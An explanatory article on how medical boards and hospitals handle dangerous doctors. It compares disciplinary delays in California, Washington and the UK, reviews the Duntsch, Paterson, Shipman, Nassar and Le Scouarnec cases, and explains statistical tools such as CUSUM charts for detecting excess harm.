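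Delay also harms doctors who have done nothing wrong. The board took 1,101 days to find that a doctor had met the required standard of care for a patient with a dangerous electrolyte imbalance and to dismiss the complaint. For seven other complaints, staff took an average of 83 days to send the closing letter after the executive director had dismissed or closed them.

### California and the UK

The median length of a case in California depends heavily on which cases are counted. The median for all matters that the board and its investigators finished in fiscal 2025–26 was 79 days, because most complaints close early. The median for cases that went on to the state's Attorney General, whose lawyers draft and prosecute formal charges, was 1,142 days.

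| Stage in California, fiscal 2025–26 | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the complaint | 162 | 43 |
| Investigation by the state's Health Quality Investigation Unit | 549 | 536 |
| Drafting formal charges | 99 | 84 |
| Charges to final outcome | 349 | 314 |
| Whole case, if it goes through the Attorney General | 1,131 | 1,142 |

The average and median lengths of a whole case are almost the same, so a few extreme cases cannot explain the three-year figure. Sexual misconduct investigations were faster than most, averaging 431 days, while those into inappropriate prescribing averaged 602.

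Prosecuted cases have become quicker since fiscal 2022–23, when they averaged 1,343 days, but the improvement may not last. Complaints rose by 24 percent in the latest year, and the number waiting at the screening unit rose by 72 percent. If the serious complaints take the usual three years, they will not affect the total time for prosecuted cases until about 2029.

The UK is faster, though still slow. Pulse's *GMC fitness-to-practise hearings taking nearly two years to process* reports a median of 95 weeks (665 days) for the year to September 2025, down from 106 weeks a year earlier and a peak of 134 in 2022/23. This is a little under three fifths of California's median, although the two regulators may measure from different start and end points. The GMC finished cases faster that year, but the number open for three years or more rose to 180.

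All these times run only to the decision, which may not restrict the doctor everywhere. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, describes how some doctors under restrictions overseas had been able to practise without any in the UK, a failure that came to light in October 2025. Most of these doctors were already registered in both places when the foreign regulator acted, but two joined the UK register after they were sanctioned. The GMC has since taken steps to restrict the doctors involved.

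### How often do boards suspend first?

Interim suspension can cut the time patients are exposed to an accused doctor from years to weeks, but boards use it sparingly. The Medical Board of California obtained 30 interim suspension orders in fiscal 2024–25, up from 13 the year before, according to its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). That year it received 9,707 complaints and filed 239 accusations, the board's term for formal charges. It therefore obtained about one interim suspension for every eight accusations.

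Orders against another 26 doctors came by other routes. Twelve were against doctors who had broken the terms of probation or an earlier suspension, six were automatic suspensions, and five followed a suspension in another state. Of all 56 orders, 28 concerned illness or the doctor's own drug or alcohol use, eight concerned gross negligence or incompetence, and only three concerned sexual misconduct. Illness and addiction are probably quicker to prove, since a failed drug test is strong evidence by itself, while a charge of unnecessary surgery needs an expert to review the records.

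California sought 65 orders that year and obtained 56. Some of those 56 were requested the year before, so the success rate is approximate, but it is high. A board that wins most of its requests is probably asking only in its strongest cases and could reasonably ask more often.

There is less evidence on speed. Ohio began to overhaul its sexual misconduct investigations about seven years ago, and its board's director, Stephanie Loucka, estimated to ProPublica that an emergency suspension in such cases had taken six weeks to nine months to file. If she is right, even Ohio's slowest emergency suspensions are much faster than an ordinary prosecution in California.

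By March 2026, Arizona's osteopathic board had criteria for identifying doctors who might need immediate suspension only in cases of sexual misconduct. One doctor drew five complaints between April 2025 and February 2026, some from other physicians. The complaints alleged that the doctor practised anaesthesia without certification, placed pillows over the faces of patients in distress, damaged major blood vessels and falsified records. The doctor continued to practise without restriction for more than 336 days. Staff told the auditors that the board had not suspended the licence because it had no criteria for complaints of this kind. The allegations are unproven, but they make a very clear case for a temporary suspension.

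The UK record looks better. The Professional Standards Authority reviewed a sample of closed GMC cases and found none in which it thought the GMC had failed to seek a necessary interim order. However, the GMC does not require staff to record risk assessments separately, and the reviewers could not always tell how or when staff had considered risk. The sample also excluded cases that were still open.

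### The Mulholland case

Washington state's medical board, the Washington Medical Commission, may suspend a doctor's licence before a hearing if the doctor is more likely than not an "immediate threat to the public health and safety". It did not do so for Mark Mulholland, an obstetrician and gynaecologist in Richland. KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, and ProPublica reconstructed the case from commission records and court filings.

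Several women allege that Mulholland conducted pelvic examinations in a painful or sexual way and made sexual remarks. He denies wrongdoing. He told the commission that he tries to be gentle and respectful and that he did not examine patients in the way the women described. The commission has not proved its charges, and he is entitled to contest them at a hearing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | His employer investigates staff allegations, concludes that he behaved inappropriately several times and puts him on a behaviour agreement |
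| January 2022 | The commission receives its first complaint of sexual misconduct against him, which it closes by the end of July without discipline |
| October and December 2023 | Two more women complain |
| February and March 2024 | An investigator submits her reports on both complaints |
| May 2024 | The commission offers an informal settlement, which he apparently does not sign |
| September 2024 | A fourth woman complains, and a commission lawyer sends the 2023 cases back for more interviews |
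| February 2025 | A fifth woman attends an appointment about which she later complains |
| April 2025 | The commission charges him with abuse and unprofessional conduct, later adding sexual misconduct |
| May 2025 | He sees patients early in the month and later goes on leave |
| June 2025 | The commission emails a notice to subscribers six weeks after the charges, and a local newspaper reports them |
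| September 2025 | He agrees to an interim order that bars him from seeing female patients |
| July 2026 | The case is still open |

The commission received its first complaint 44 months before the interim order, although he had stopped working at the clinic about four months before the order, when he went on leave. Exposure time was about six years, counting from the 2019 reports to his employer, which included allegations of improper contact with patients. Official statistics would show almost none of this, because the 2022 complaint would count as a case closed in about six months and the later complaints would not appear among closed cases.

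The commission had understandable reasons for closing the first complaint. Its records showed no earlier accusations of sexual misconduct against Mulholland, and a nurse who was in the room said the examination seemed no longer or more painful than usual. By March 2024 the evidence was much stronger. The commission had complaints from three women, two of whom described similar movements during the examination, and critical statements from three current or former colleagues. Two other colleagues had no concerns of their own. By September he had been the subject of six complaints since 2022, including one about rudeness and a second report of the fourth woman's allegations. Only 11 of Washington's roughly 41,000 physicians and physician assistants had as many.

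Kyle Karinen, the commission's executive director, said that the agency had not been slow and had to work within the system lawmakers created. The legal test for suspension partly supports him, because the commission must meet the same standard of proof that many boards use for a final order, and must do so before the evidence is complete. But there were other ways to protect patients. The order of September 2025 kept the doctor away from female patients while preserving his right to a hearing, and the commission could have sought something similar in early 2024. It may have tried, but the terms of its settlement offer are blacked out in the public copy.

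Eighteen more complaints arrived in the three months after the newspaper story, and at least 84 patients have sued Mulholland or his employer, which also denies wrongdoing. These complaints are weaker evidence than the earlier ones, because the women may have read each other's accounts and some now have a financial claim. Even so, the commission might have learned much less if the charges had stayed out of the news.

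### Late public notices in Washington

Since 1984, Washington law has required regulators to send press releases to the news media when they charge a doctor. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards, no other state has such a rule. In 2026 KUOW and ProPublica checked how well the commission had followed the law for charged doctors whose licences remained unrestricted.

Thirteen known emails or press releases since May 2024 announced charges while a case was still open, five of them more than two months after the charges. In another 12 cases, the commission notified the public only after resolving the matter, and four more doctors had not appeared in any notice by July 6, 2026. If each of the 13 notices concerned a different doctor, the public heard within two months about only 8 of the 29 doctors. The commission took more than nine months to announce charges of sexual misconduct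 involving five co-workers against one doctor, whose lawyer says he disputes them.

The emails also reached few people because they went only to subscribers. They gave a doctor's name, the date and the location, but not the alleged conduct. The commission says this satisfied the law, and two legal experts agreed that it conceivably could. The commission also points out that it posted charges in its online database, where patients could find them if they knew to search for the doctor.

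One of Mulholland's patients saw him on May 1, 2025, two days after the commission filed its charges, and has since accused him in court of abusing her at that appointment. She told the reporters she would not have gone if she had known about the charges. The commission has promised to make charges more visible. On May 29, 2026, the day it answered the reporters' questions, it sent subscribers four notices, the first they had received since June 2025.

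## How did surgeons with visibly bad results keep operating?

Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon in Texas, and Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in England, kept operating long after colleagues had seen them harm patients. Juries later convicted both men of crimes against their patients, so courts have tested much of the evidence, as they have not yet done in the Mulholland case.

### Duntsch in Dallas

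Duntsch received his Texas licence in December 2010, according to CBS News' *Plano Doctor Suspended After Two Patient Deaths* (2013). In 2011 he began operating at Baylor Regional Medical Center in Plano, near Dallas. Martin, Lambert and Shughart, who prosecuted him, write in *Taking down Dr. Death* (2017) that most of his first 11 operations had some complication or oddity, but none serious enough to attract attention, and the run of severe injuries began with the twelfth.

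Most of the dates below come from trial testimony set out in the appeal court's majority opinion, *Christopher Daniel Duntsch v. The State of Texas* (Lang, 2018). The later dates come mainly from ProPublica's 2018 reconstruction of the case.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2011 | Surgery leaves Passmore with a limp, nerve pain and incontinence | The assisting surgeon, who refuses to work with Duntsch again |
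| 11 January 2012 | Morguloff loses normal use of his left foot | Another assisting surgeon |
| 2 February 2012 | Summers, a childhood friend, wakes with his arms and legs paralysed | Baylor, which begins an internal review |
| 12 March 2012 | Martin bleeds to death after a routine operation | Baylor, which finds Duntsch at fault in this case and the last |
| 20 April 2012 | Duntsch resigns from Baylor | Baylor files no report with the data bank |
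| 24–25 July 2012 | Brown suffers a fatal stroke after surgery, and Efurd is left with permanent nerve damage | Dallas Medical Center, which stops him operating there that week |
| Summer 2012 | Doctors complain to the Texas Medical Board | The board |
| December 2012 | Troy's vocal cords and an artery are cut at an outpatient centre | A surgeon who had already complained to the board |
| June 2013 | Glidewell's oesophagus and an artery are cut, and a sponge is left in the wound | The same surgeon, who writes to the board again |
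| 26 June 2013 | The board suspends the licence | The public |
| 6 December 2013 | The board revokes the licence | The public |

Baylor had its best chance to stop Duntsch after the Summers operation. Its peer review committee, senior doctors who examine colleagues' work, asked him not to schedule surgery for two weeks and sent him for drug testing after Summers told a nurse that the two of them had taken cocaine the night before the operation. The test was negative, and years later Summers admitted he had made the story up because he felt abandoned. The hospital let Duntsch return after about three weeks, before an outside review of the operation was finished. The committee asked him to perform only minor procedures.

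His next patient, Kellie Martin, needed what one expert at the trial called the most common spine operation, with a death rate below one in 10,000. Limiting a surgeon to easy cases protects patients only if the surgeon can do them, and nobody had yet established that Duntsch could. According to the Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* (2013), a surgeon who had worked with him understood that Baylor was also supposed to supervise every operation, but it did not supervise this one.

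Baylor's executive committee then blamed Duntsch for both Martin's death and Summers's paralysis, recommended telling the state board, and told him that he would never operate there again. But the hospital let him resign, and lawyers negotiated a letter stating that "all areas of concern" about him "have been closed". The hospital did not report him to the board or the NPDB. According to ProPublica, it had no duty to report him to the NPDB because his resignation was technically voluntary and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. State health authorities fined Baylor $100,000 in 2014 over its failure to report, but withdrew the penalty a year later without public explanation.

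### Two hospitals, two decisions

In July 2012 Methodist Hospital in McKinney turned Duntsch down because of "substandard or inadequate care" at Baylor, but Dallas Medical Center gave him temporary privileges while it was still checking his references. Its chief executive testified that Baylor had reported no issues and said he resigned voluntarily, and that Duntsch had described a single complication among many operations.

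Baylor eventually sent Dallas Medical Center its finding that his care of Summers and Martin had fallen below the required standard, but the letter was dated 31 August, more than five weeks after the operations on Brown and Efurd. Methodist's refusal in July shows that a hospital could learn enough to reject him, but its own report to the NPDB was dated 15 January 2013. In May 2013, University General, another Dallas hospital, still held a dinner to celebrate his arrival.

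Accounts of Duntsch's departure from Dallas Medical Center differ. The chief of surgery testified that the hospital revoked Duntsch's privileges on 27 July. ProPublica reports that the hospital let him resign and did not notify the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). A surgeon who repaired one of the injuries told the Texas Observer that the chief executive fired Duntsch and reported him to the medical board.

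Accounts also differ on when the board first heard of him. The Texas Observer, citing Randall Kirby, the surgeon who had assisted in Morguloff's operation, puts the first complaint about a month before the July operations. ProPublica traces the first report to Allan Shulkin, a doctor on the board, and dates it after those operations. If the Texas Observer is right, the board already had a complaint about him when he operated on Brown and Efurd.

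### What colleagues saw at the time

Duntsch's colleagues could see that something was wrong without statistics. Mark Hoyle, who assisted with the Passmore operation, testified that Duntsch was working next to the spinal cord with so much blood pooled that he could not see what he was doing. Hoyle physically stopped him, told him he was dangerous, and cancelled three other operations they had planned together. When blood loss in the Summers operation reached 800 millilitres, several times the usual amount, the anaesthetist asked whether everything was all right. Duntsch said yes, and the loss eventually reached 1,900 millilitres.

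An X-ray technician, a nurse and the device manufacturer's representative all testified that they or others had told Duntsch during Efurd's operation that the hardware was in the wrong place. He replied that he could see where it was. Images taken during the operation showed part of it in muscle instead of bone.

Some of the evidence that people doubted Duntsch dates from 2012, so it matters less that those who testified five years later may have remembered their doubts as clearer than they were. Hoyle cancelled his operations with Duntsch straight away. The anaesthetist in Efurd's operation wrote in the notes that the device was probably misplaced and that Duntsch often ignored the pooling blood. Baylor's committee reached its conclusions within weeks of Martin's death.

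After Duntsch's arrest in 2015, prosecutors subpoenaed his training records and found that he had performed fewer than 100 operations by the end of his residency and fellowship, while a neurosurgery resident normally does about 1,000. Yet in 2010 the head of neurosurgery at the hospital where he trained had rated his skills "good" or "excellent" in a recommendation to Baylor. In a call that a Texas doctor recorded in 2012, the same man acknowledged that the university had sent Duntsch to a programme for impaired doctors after a complaint about drug use. His residency supervisors could have known about both problems before he treated anyone in Texas.

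### Most of the patients came after July 2012

Prosecutors counted 38 patients and ProPublica counted 37, and both concluded that 33 were injured. No court made these findings. The jury convicted Duntsch only over his treatment of Efurd, and the board found substandard care of six patients in its agreed order, listed in the Texas Medical Board's *TMB disciplines 29 physicians at December meeting, adopts rule changes* (2013). Some of the 33 injuries were minor.

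The prosecutors' sequence can be used to estimate when the injuries happened. The first 11 patients, plus those whose operations the prosecutors and trial witnesses describe, make about 18 by the end of July 2012. That leaves 19 or 20 for the next eleven months. Only four or five patients in the whole series escaped injury, so even if all of them were in the later group, at least 15 of the 33 injured patients must have had surgery after Dallas Medical Center stopped him.

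Martin and Brown had died and Summers had been paralysed by the end of July 2012, so faster action by the board that summer would have come too late for the three patients with the worst outcomes. Baylor could have prevented Martin's death by waiting for the outside review, and Brown's by telling the next hospital what it had found. But most of the patients Duntsch operated on after the first warning had their surgery while the board was investigating him.

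The board could have stopped Duntsch sooner. Since June 2003 it had been able to suspend a doctor without notice or a hearing if continued practice threatened public welfare, according to the Texas State Board of Medical Examiners' *Medical Board Suspends License of Dallas Physician* (2003). It used the power ten days after the governor signed the law. It delayed suspending Duntsch partly because it thought it needed to prove a pattern of injuries. Irvin Zeitler, who led the board then, told ProPublica that complications are not uncommon in neurosurgery and that members found it hard to believe a trained surgeon could be so unskilled.

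The suspension was based on four patients treated between January 2012 and June 2013, CBS News reported. They included the two who died and the one with the sponge. The fourth must have been treated in January 2012, so three of the four cases had occurred by the end of July 2012. The board may not have had the records or an expert opinion by then.

Shulkin told ProPublica that if Baylor had reported Duntsch properly, the board would probably have met within days. The board's response to the complaints it did receive casts some doubt on that, but Baylor's internal findings would have been much stronger evidence than letters from outside surgeons.

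### How many bad outcomes make a pattern?

The appeal judges disagreed about what a run of injuries can prove. The majority upheld the conviction in 2018 because a jury could infer from the earlier operations that Duntsch knew he was reasonably certain to injure Efurd. Schenck (2018), dissenting in *Christopher Daniel Duntsch v. The State of Texas*, called the prosecution a test case for applying this criminal law to medicine. He objected that the state had shown five complications "out of an unknown total patient population" and had not worked out the probability of harm to any one patient. He thought the evidence supported recklessness, a lesser degree of guilt. The majority replied that Duntsch's lawyers had fought to keep evidence of other operations out of the trial, and that the defence's expert had called so many rare complications in so short a time extremely unusual.

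Schenck's question about the total is a good one for a board too, and the prosecutors' count helps to answer it. By the time Duntsch started on Efurd, five of roughly 18 patients had suffered grave harm. Suppose that a competent surgeon would seriously injure 2 percent of such patients, which is generous for operations that the defence's expert agreed were low risk. The chance of five or more in 18 is then

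$$\sum_{k=5}^{18}\binom{18}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{18-k} \approx \frac{1}{45{,}000}.$$

After the Summers operation there had been three in 14. A competent surgeon has about a one in 400 chance of a run that bad, so among several thousand competent surgeons, a few would have one through luck alone. The numbers in February 2012 therefore justified keeping Duntsch out of surgery until someone had examined his work, but not ending his career. By late July, luck was no longer a serious explanation. His results don't establish what he knew during the operation, which was the issue at trial, because a deluded surgeon can have the same results as a malicious one. But a board doesn't need to know which he is to decide whether to protect patients.

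### Paterson in the West Midlands

Paterson kept operating for much longer. From 1998 he worked for the public body (an NHS trust) that ran Solihull Hospital, near Birmingham. The trust appointed him even though another local hospital had suspended him in 1996 after he harmed a patient during an operation. He also treated private patients at two hospitals now owned by the company Spire.

He injured patients in two main ways. He performed what he called a "cleavage-sparing" mastectomy on some women with breast cancer, leaving behind tissue that a mastectomy is meant to remove. The cancer could return in that tissue. He also falsely told private patients that they had cancer or were at high risk of it, then operated on them unnecessarily.

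Colleagues at the trust raised concerns about Ian Paterson's incomplete mastectomies in 2003, but he kept operating after an internal investigation. When the concerns returned in 2007, managers told him to stop leaving tissue behind but let him continue to operate. The trust and Spire did not stop him until 2011, and the General Medical Council suspended him in 2012. In April 2017 a jury convicted him of wounding ten private patients, and a tribunal struck him off the register that July. The Court of Appeal later raised his prison sentence from 15 years to 20.

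Eight of his thirteen years at the trust came after the 2003 warning. The evidence was harder to see than in Duntsch's case, since a woman with an incomplete mastectomy could go home feeling well. But the specialists who treated her next could find breast tissue that should have been removed.

No single figure shows how many patients Paterson harmed. The criminal trial covered ten, chosen to prove a case. A 2017 settlement set up a £37 million fund for about 750 private patients. Graham James, the bishop who chaired the independent inquiry, reported in 2020 that Paterson had treated more than 11,000 people. Many of them received proper care, and working out which ones did not was a large task.

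### Recalling past patients

Suspending a surgeon protects only future patients. A recall is an attempt to find past patients, tell them what may have gone wrong, and examine or treat them if necessary. Paterson's mastectomy patients needed this urgently, even if they had no symptoms, because cancer could still develop in the tissue he had left behind. Women who had undergone unnecessary surgery first needed to be told that they had never had cancer.

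The NHS trust at first reviewed only some of his patients and began a wider recall in 2011. Nearly nine years later, the inquiry still could not assume that everyone had been reached. It recommended that both the trust and Spire check that all his patients had been recalled, and that the country adopt a common framework for recalling and communicating with patients. A hospital planning a recall has to decide how far back to go, whom to contact first and who will re-examine the records. It also has to find people who have moved and tell the families of those who have died.

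Duntsch's patients mostly learned about their injuries one by one. Morguloff went to another neurosurgeon, who found loose hardware and bone fragments pressing on a nerve but could repair only part of the damage. Passmore has a screw in his spinal canal, which prosecutors said surgeons cannot remove because he might bleed to death. According to ProPublica, prosecutors contacted every patient Duntsch had operated on, or the survivors, as they prepared charges in 2015, two years after the suspension. They did this to build a criminal case, not to arrange treatment.

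### How much can two cases prove?

Both cases show that colleagues do not always stop a surgeon they can see is dangerous, and that a restriction at one hospital can leave patients elsewhere exposed. They cannot show how often this happens, since both became famous because the safeguards failed. If hospitals quietly stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous surgeons, the hundredth would still produce a story like Duntsch's. Methodist's refusal to take Duntsch was a safeguard that worked, and it would have received no attention if every other hospital had also refused him.

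The Texas Observer cites a study for Public Citizen that found 793 Texas doctors who had lost hospital privileges between 1990 and 2011. The state's board had taken serious action in fewer than half of the cases. This fits the national figures from the NPDB and suggests that the board's weak response to hospital findings was not limited to Duntsch's case. It does not mean that hundreds of Texas doctors were as dangerous as he was.

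Extreme cases are also a poor guide to how quickly a more ordinary bad surgeon could be detected. Suppose a competent surgeon injures a share $p$ of patients and a bad one injures a share $q$. The number of operations it typically takes before the bad surgeon's record is twenty times likelier under $q$ than under $p$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}.$$

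With $p$ at 2 percent, it takes two or three operations to detect a surgeon who injures half of all patients, but about 380 to detect one who injures 4 percent, twice the normal rate. The second surgeon could work for a year or more before the results alone looked suspicious, and colleagues might never see anything shocking enough to make them stop an operation. But a board may find moderate incompetence easier to believe than a record like Duntsch's, which board members doubted partly because it was so bad.

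## How did doctors who concealed deliberate harm stay licensed?

Harold Shipman, Larry Nassar and Joël Le Scouarnec left much less visible evidence than Duntsch, whose colleagues could see the blood and the misplaced hardware. Shipman, a family doctor (GP) in England, killed patients and certified their deaths as natural. Nassar, a sports doctor in Michigan, passed off sexual assault as treatment. Le Scouarnec, a surgeon in western France, abused children in hospital, many of them while they were under anaesthetic or waking from it. Courts have convicted all three, and in each case somebody in authority had a warning years before the doctor stopped practising.

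### Shipman's drug convictions

The first warning about Shipman came in September 1975, when his partners at a practice in Todmorden, in the north of England, discovered that he had been dishonestly obtaining controlled drugs for himself. The following February he pleaded guilty to eight offences involving pethidine, an opioid painkiller, including two of forging a prescription, and asked the court to take 74 similar offences into account. The court fined him and ordered him to pay compensation. According to the Shipman Inquiry's *First Report* (2002), the GMC took no disciplinary action, and the Home Office, a government ministry, did not use its power to bar him from handling such drugs.

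The GMC sent Shipman a warning. The inquiry's chair, the judge Dame Janet Smith, later concluded that it had treated him as it treated other addicted doctors, and she did not criticise it for trying to rehabilitate him, according to the news report *Shipman Inquiry reprimands medical profession*. She was much more critical of the GMC in general, saying it had "focused too much on being fair to doctors", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*. However, the GMC had never held enough information to uncover the murders.

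That seems a fair judgement on the decision not to strike him off, since very few addicted doctors kill anyone. The lack of any lasting limit on his access to opioids is harder to defend. Shipman announced that he would never carry controlled drugs again, so he did not have to keep a register of them. He then obtained large quantities by other means, including 12,000 milligrams of diamorphine (medical heroin) on one occasion in 1996, in the name of a dying patient, which was enough to kill about 360 people. He had forged prescriptions before and might have found a way around a ban, but a pharmacist who knew about the ban would have had a reason to refuse him.

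The Shipman Inquiry found that Shipman killed 215 patients, 214 of them after the convictions. It found that he killed one in Todmorden in March 1975, 71 while working at a seven-doctor practice in Hyde, near Manchester, which he joined in 1977, and 143 after he set up on his own in 1992. The inquiry suspected him in 45 more deaths, and in a later report Smith estimated that he had killed about 250 patients in his whole career.

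Shipman's usual method was an injection of diamorphine, often given to an elderly woman at home. He completed the death certificate himself for all but three of the 215 victims. He should have reported a sudden death at home, without a previous serious illness, to the coroner, who investigates unexplained deaths. He avoided this by claiming to know the cause and persuading relatives that a post-mortem was unnecessary. Most families chose cremation, for which a second doctor had to confirm the cause of death and a third had to check the forms. Many of the second doctors did not question the relatives, who could have told them that the patient had been well that morning.

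### The police investigation of March 1998

Linda Reynolds, a GP at the practice across the road from Shipman's, reported her suspicions about him to the coroner on 24 March 1998. Her practice had 9,500 patients, 14 of whom had died in three months. In the same period Shipman, who had about a third as many patients, had asked her practice to countersign cremation forms for 16 of his. Most were elderly women whom he had found dead at home, alone and fully dressed.

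Reynolds had enough to rule out bad luck. Shipman had about a quarter of the two practices' combined patients, so if both had the same death rate, each of the 30 deaths had one chance in four of being his. The chance of 16 or more was then

$$\sum_{k=16}^{30}\binom{30}{k}(0.25)^k(0.75)^{30-k} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}200}.$$

The comparison made Shipman's death count look lower than it was, because his 16 left out burials, hospital deaths and any cremation form that another practice had signed. The police could check whether his patients were older or sicker, which might have explained the deaths.

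The Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* (2003) describes a police investigation by Detective Inspector David Smith, who did not understand why the death rates among Shipman's patients mattered and did not ask. The local register office gave him copies of only 19 or 20 of the 31 death certificates Shipman had signed in six months. Smith never looked Shipman up on the national police computer, which would have shown Shipman's drug convictions, although Linda Reynolds, a local GP, had told him that if Shipman was killing patients, he was doing it with a drug.

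She had also told him that two of Shipman's dead patients were still at the undertaker's. The police could have asked the coroner for an autopsy on either body, and the Shipman Inquiry thought the coroner would probably have agreed. Tests would have found morphine, because the body converts diamorphine to morphine. Both bodies were cremated, the second on 30 March.

The police relied instead on the dead patients' medical notes. Alan Banks, a doctor who advised the local health authority, examined 14 sets. Thirteen of the patients were women, twelve had died at home, and Shipman had been present around the time of death in ten cases. Banks looked for a set of features common to every death, and when some deaths lacked some of them, he concluded that there was no pattern. He told the detective that he would have referred a few of the deaths, perhaps only two, to the coroner, but he put the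 gaps in those notes down to the computer system. He knew and respected Shipman, and the Shipman Inquiry concluded that he could not open his mind to the possibility of murder.

The police closed the case on 17 April, and Shipman had killed three more women by 24 June. The last was Kathleen Grundy, whose daughter told the police that somebody had forged her mother's will in Shipman's favour. Her complaint led the police to exhume the body, which contained morphine, and to arrest Shipman in September. The GMC removed him from the register only after a jury convicted him in January 2000 of 15 murders.

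A coroner, a pathologist and several doctors missed clues that might have exposed him in 1985 and perhaps saved 100 lives, The Independent reported from the inquiry's findings.

### Nassar's medical explanation

Nassar worked at Michigan State University and was the national gymnastics team's doctor. He assaulted girls and young women during appointments and told them he was treating back or hip pain by working on the muscles and ligaments of the pelvis. Some physiotherapists and osteopaths do treat pelvic pain internally, with consent and gloves, so his false explanation could sound plausible. Parents were sometimes in the room, and he positioned himself to block their view.

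Two gymnasts have said they told the university's gymnastics coach about Nassar in 1997, but the coach said she did not remember this. In 2004 a 17-year-old patient went to the police in Meridian Township, near the university. Nassar gave the officers a slide presentation about his technique, and they closed the case without sending it to a prosecutor. The township apologised to her in 2018.

The university had its clearest warning in 2014, when a recent graduate complained that Nassar had assaulted her at an appointment. Its investigator consulted medical specialists who had ties to both the university and Nassar. They said the treatment was medically appropriate, and the university cleared him. He went back to seeing patients that summer under conditions set by a dean, including having another person in the room for sensitive procedures, but nobody made sure that he followed them. A jury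 later convicted the dean of neglecting his duty.

USA Gymnastics reported Nassar to the FBI in July 2015 and soon quietly ended its relationship with him, but he continued to treat patients at the university. The US Justice Department's inspector general found in 2021 that FBI agents had failed to respond with the urgency the allegations required. Citing civil court documents, the inspector general said Nassar had allegedly abused 70 or more young athletes between the July 2015 report to the FBI and September 2016.

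The case advanced in August 2016, when Rachael Denhollander, a former gymnast and a lawyer, went to the university police and told her story to the Indianapolis Star. She brought a nurse's 2004 record of her account of the abuse, and medical literature on genuine pelvic treatment. The university dismissed Nassar in September. Prosecutors charged him in November, and police found thousands of images of child abuse on his hard drives. Michigan suspended his licence in January 2017 and revoked it in April. By then almost twenty years had passed since the first reported complaint to the university, and about thirteen since the complaint to the police.

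Nassar later pleaded guilty. The police in 2004 and the university's investigator in 2014 both treated the main question as a medical one and let him or his colleagues answer it. An outside specialist could have asked two simpler questions: whether he had explained the procedure and obtained consent, and why he had not worn gloves.

### Le Scouarnec's conviction

The warning about Le Scouarnec was a criminal conviction for an offence against children. The FBI had given French investigators the details of people who had paid for access to child abuse images online, including his. In November 2005 a court in Vannes, Brittany, gave him a four-month suspended sentence but did not restrict his work as a surgeon.

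Le Scouarnec was then working at the public hospital in Quimperlé, where he operated on children as well as adults. A psychiatrist there, Thierry Bonvalot, learned of the conviction in 2006. He confronted Le Scouarnec, urged him to resign and wrote to the hospital's management. The hospital, which needed surgeons, kept him. The medical order, the French body that registers doctors and runs their disciplinary system, also learned of the conviction. Its local council referred the matter to the state health authorities but brought no disciplinary case. In 2008 Le Scouarnec moved to a hospital in Jonzac, in the south-west, whose director later told a court she had known about the conviction when she recruited him.

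He worked there until 2017, when a six-year-old neighbour told her parents what he had done to her. Police searched his house and found diaries recording decades of abuse, with patients' names. In 2020 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for crimes against four children. In May 2025 a second court sentenced him to 20 years for raping or sexually assaulting 299 people, most of them child patients, between 1989 and 2014. Many victims learned of the abuse only when the police contacted them.

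The conviction did not prove that he had touched a patient, and a board needs to be fairly sure before it revokes a licence. But he could have kept his licence and been barred from treating children, or from ever being alone with one. Such a restriction would have burdened him and the hospital much less than revocation, so much weaker evidence could have justified it. The offences for which the second court sentenced him continued for nine years after the conviction in Vannes.

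### Reputation and control of the records

All three men did the visible parts of their jobs well. Many patients thought Shipman the best doctor in Hyde, Nassar treated Olympic gymnasts, and Le Scouarnec was an experienced surgeon whom small hospitals had trouble replacing. Incompetent doctors are less likely to earn praise from patients and colleagues, so such praise is useful evidence against a charge of incompetence. It is very weak evidence against a charge of deliberate harm, because a doctor who wants access to victims has strong reason to be charming and skilled.

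Bayes' theorem makes the point more exact. Spiegelhalter (2019), in *Learning from Data*, a lecture by a statistician who gave evidence to the Shipman Inquiry, states it as

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{innocent})}.$$

If murderous doctors are about as likely to be popular as innocent ones, a doctor's popularity barely changes the odds that the doctor is a murderer.

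The investigators had a better reason for disbelief: murder by doctors is extremely rare. Suppose one GP in 27,000, roughly the number in England and Wales at the time, was killing patients. Evidence a thousand times more likely to come from a killer than from an innocent doctor would raise the odds to only 1 in 27, or a probability of about 4 percent. Banks was therefore right to think that an innocent explanation was more likely at the outset, but wrong to stop looking for that reason. A 4 percent chance that a GP is murdering his patients easily justifies a toxicology test, even though it is far too low to convict him.

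Each case looked weaker than it was because the doctor controlled the records. Banks judged Shipman by Shipman's own notes, and evidence at the trial showed that Shipman had backdated entries on his computer to invent symptoms for patients he had killed. Nassar gave the police the medical account of his own conduct. Le Scouarnec's patients were often unconscious, so there was nobody to complain. The three men were exposed by evidence they had not prepared for an investigator: morphine in a body, a nurse's old note, seized hard drives and a private diary.

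### How a control chart adds up deaths

Death counts are also evidence that a doctor cannot easily alter. Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice for the government, compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local GPs. In 2001 he estimated 236 excess deaths, with a range of 198 to 277. The later inquiry investigated individual deaths, which Baker had not done, and confirmed 215 killings, or 260 with suspicious cases included. Baker's estimate falls between those two totals.

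Baker could look back over a whole career, but a regulator watching a doctor from year to year has to decide when an excess is large enough to act on. If it tests often enough, even an average doctor will eventually look suspicious by chance. During the Second World War, statisticians developed tests that allowed for repeated checking, for use in inspecting armaments in factories. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart followed in 1954, also for industry, and statisticians later adapted it for medicine.

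The chart keeps a running score for each doctor. Let $p$ be a patient's expected chance of dying over the period, given age and health, and $R$ the increase in the odds of death that the chart is meant to detect. The article *Debate*, on ways to monitor surgeons, gives the amount to add for each patient as

$$m = \begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{R}{1-p+Rp} & \text{if the patient dies}\\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1}{1-p+Rp} & \text{if the patient survives.}\end{cases}$$

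With $R = 2$ and $p$ at 1 percent, a death adds 0.68 to the score and a survival subtracts 0.01. A doctor with 1,000 such patients a year would expect ten deaths, which would lower the score by about 3. Twenty deaths would raise it by about 3.9. The chart resets any score below zero to zero. This prevents a doctor from using twenty good years to offset later excess deaths, which is more or less what Shipman's reputation allowed him to do.

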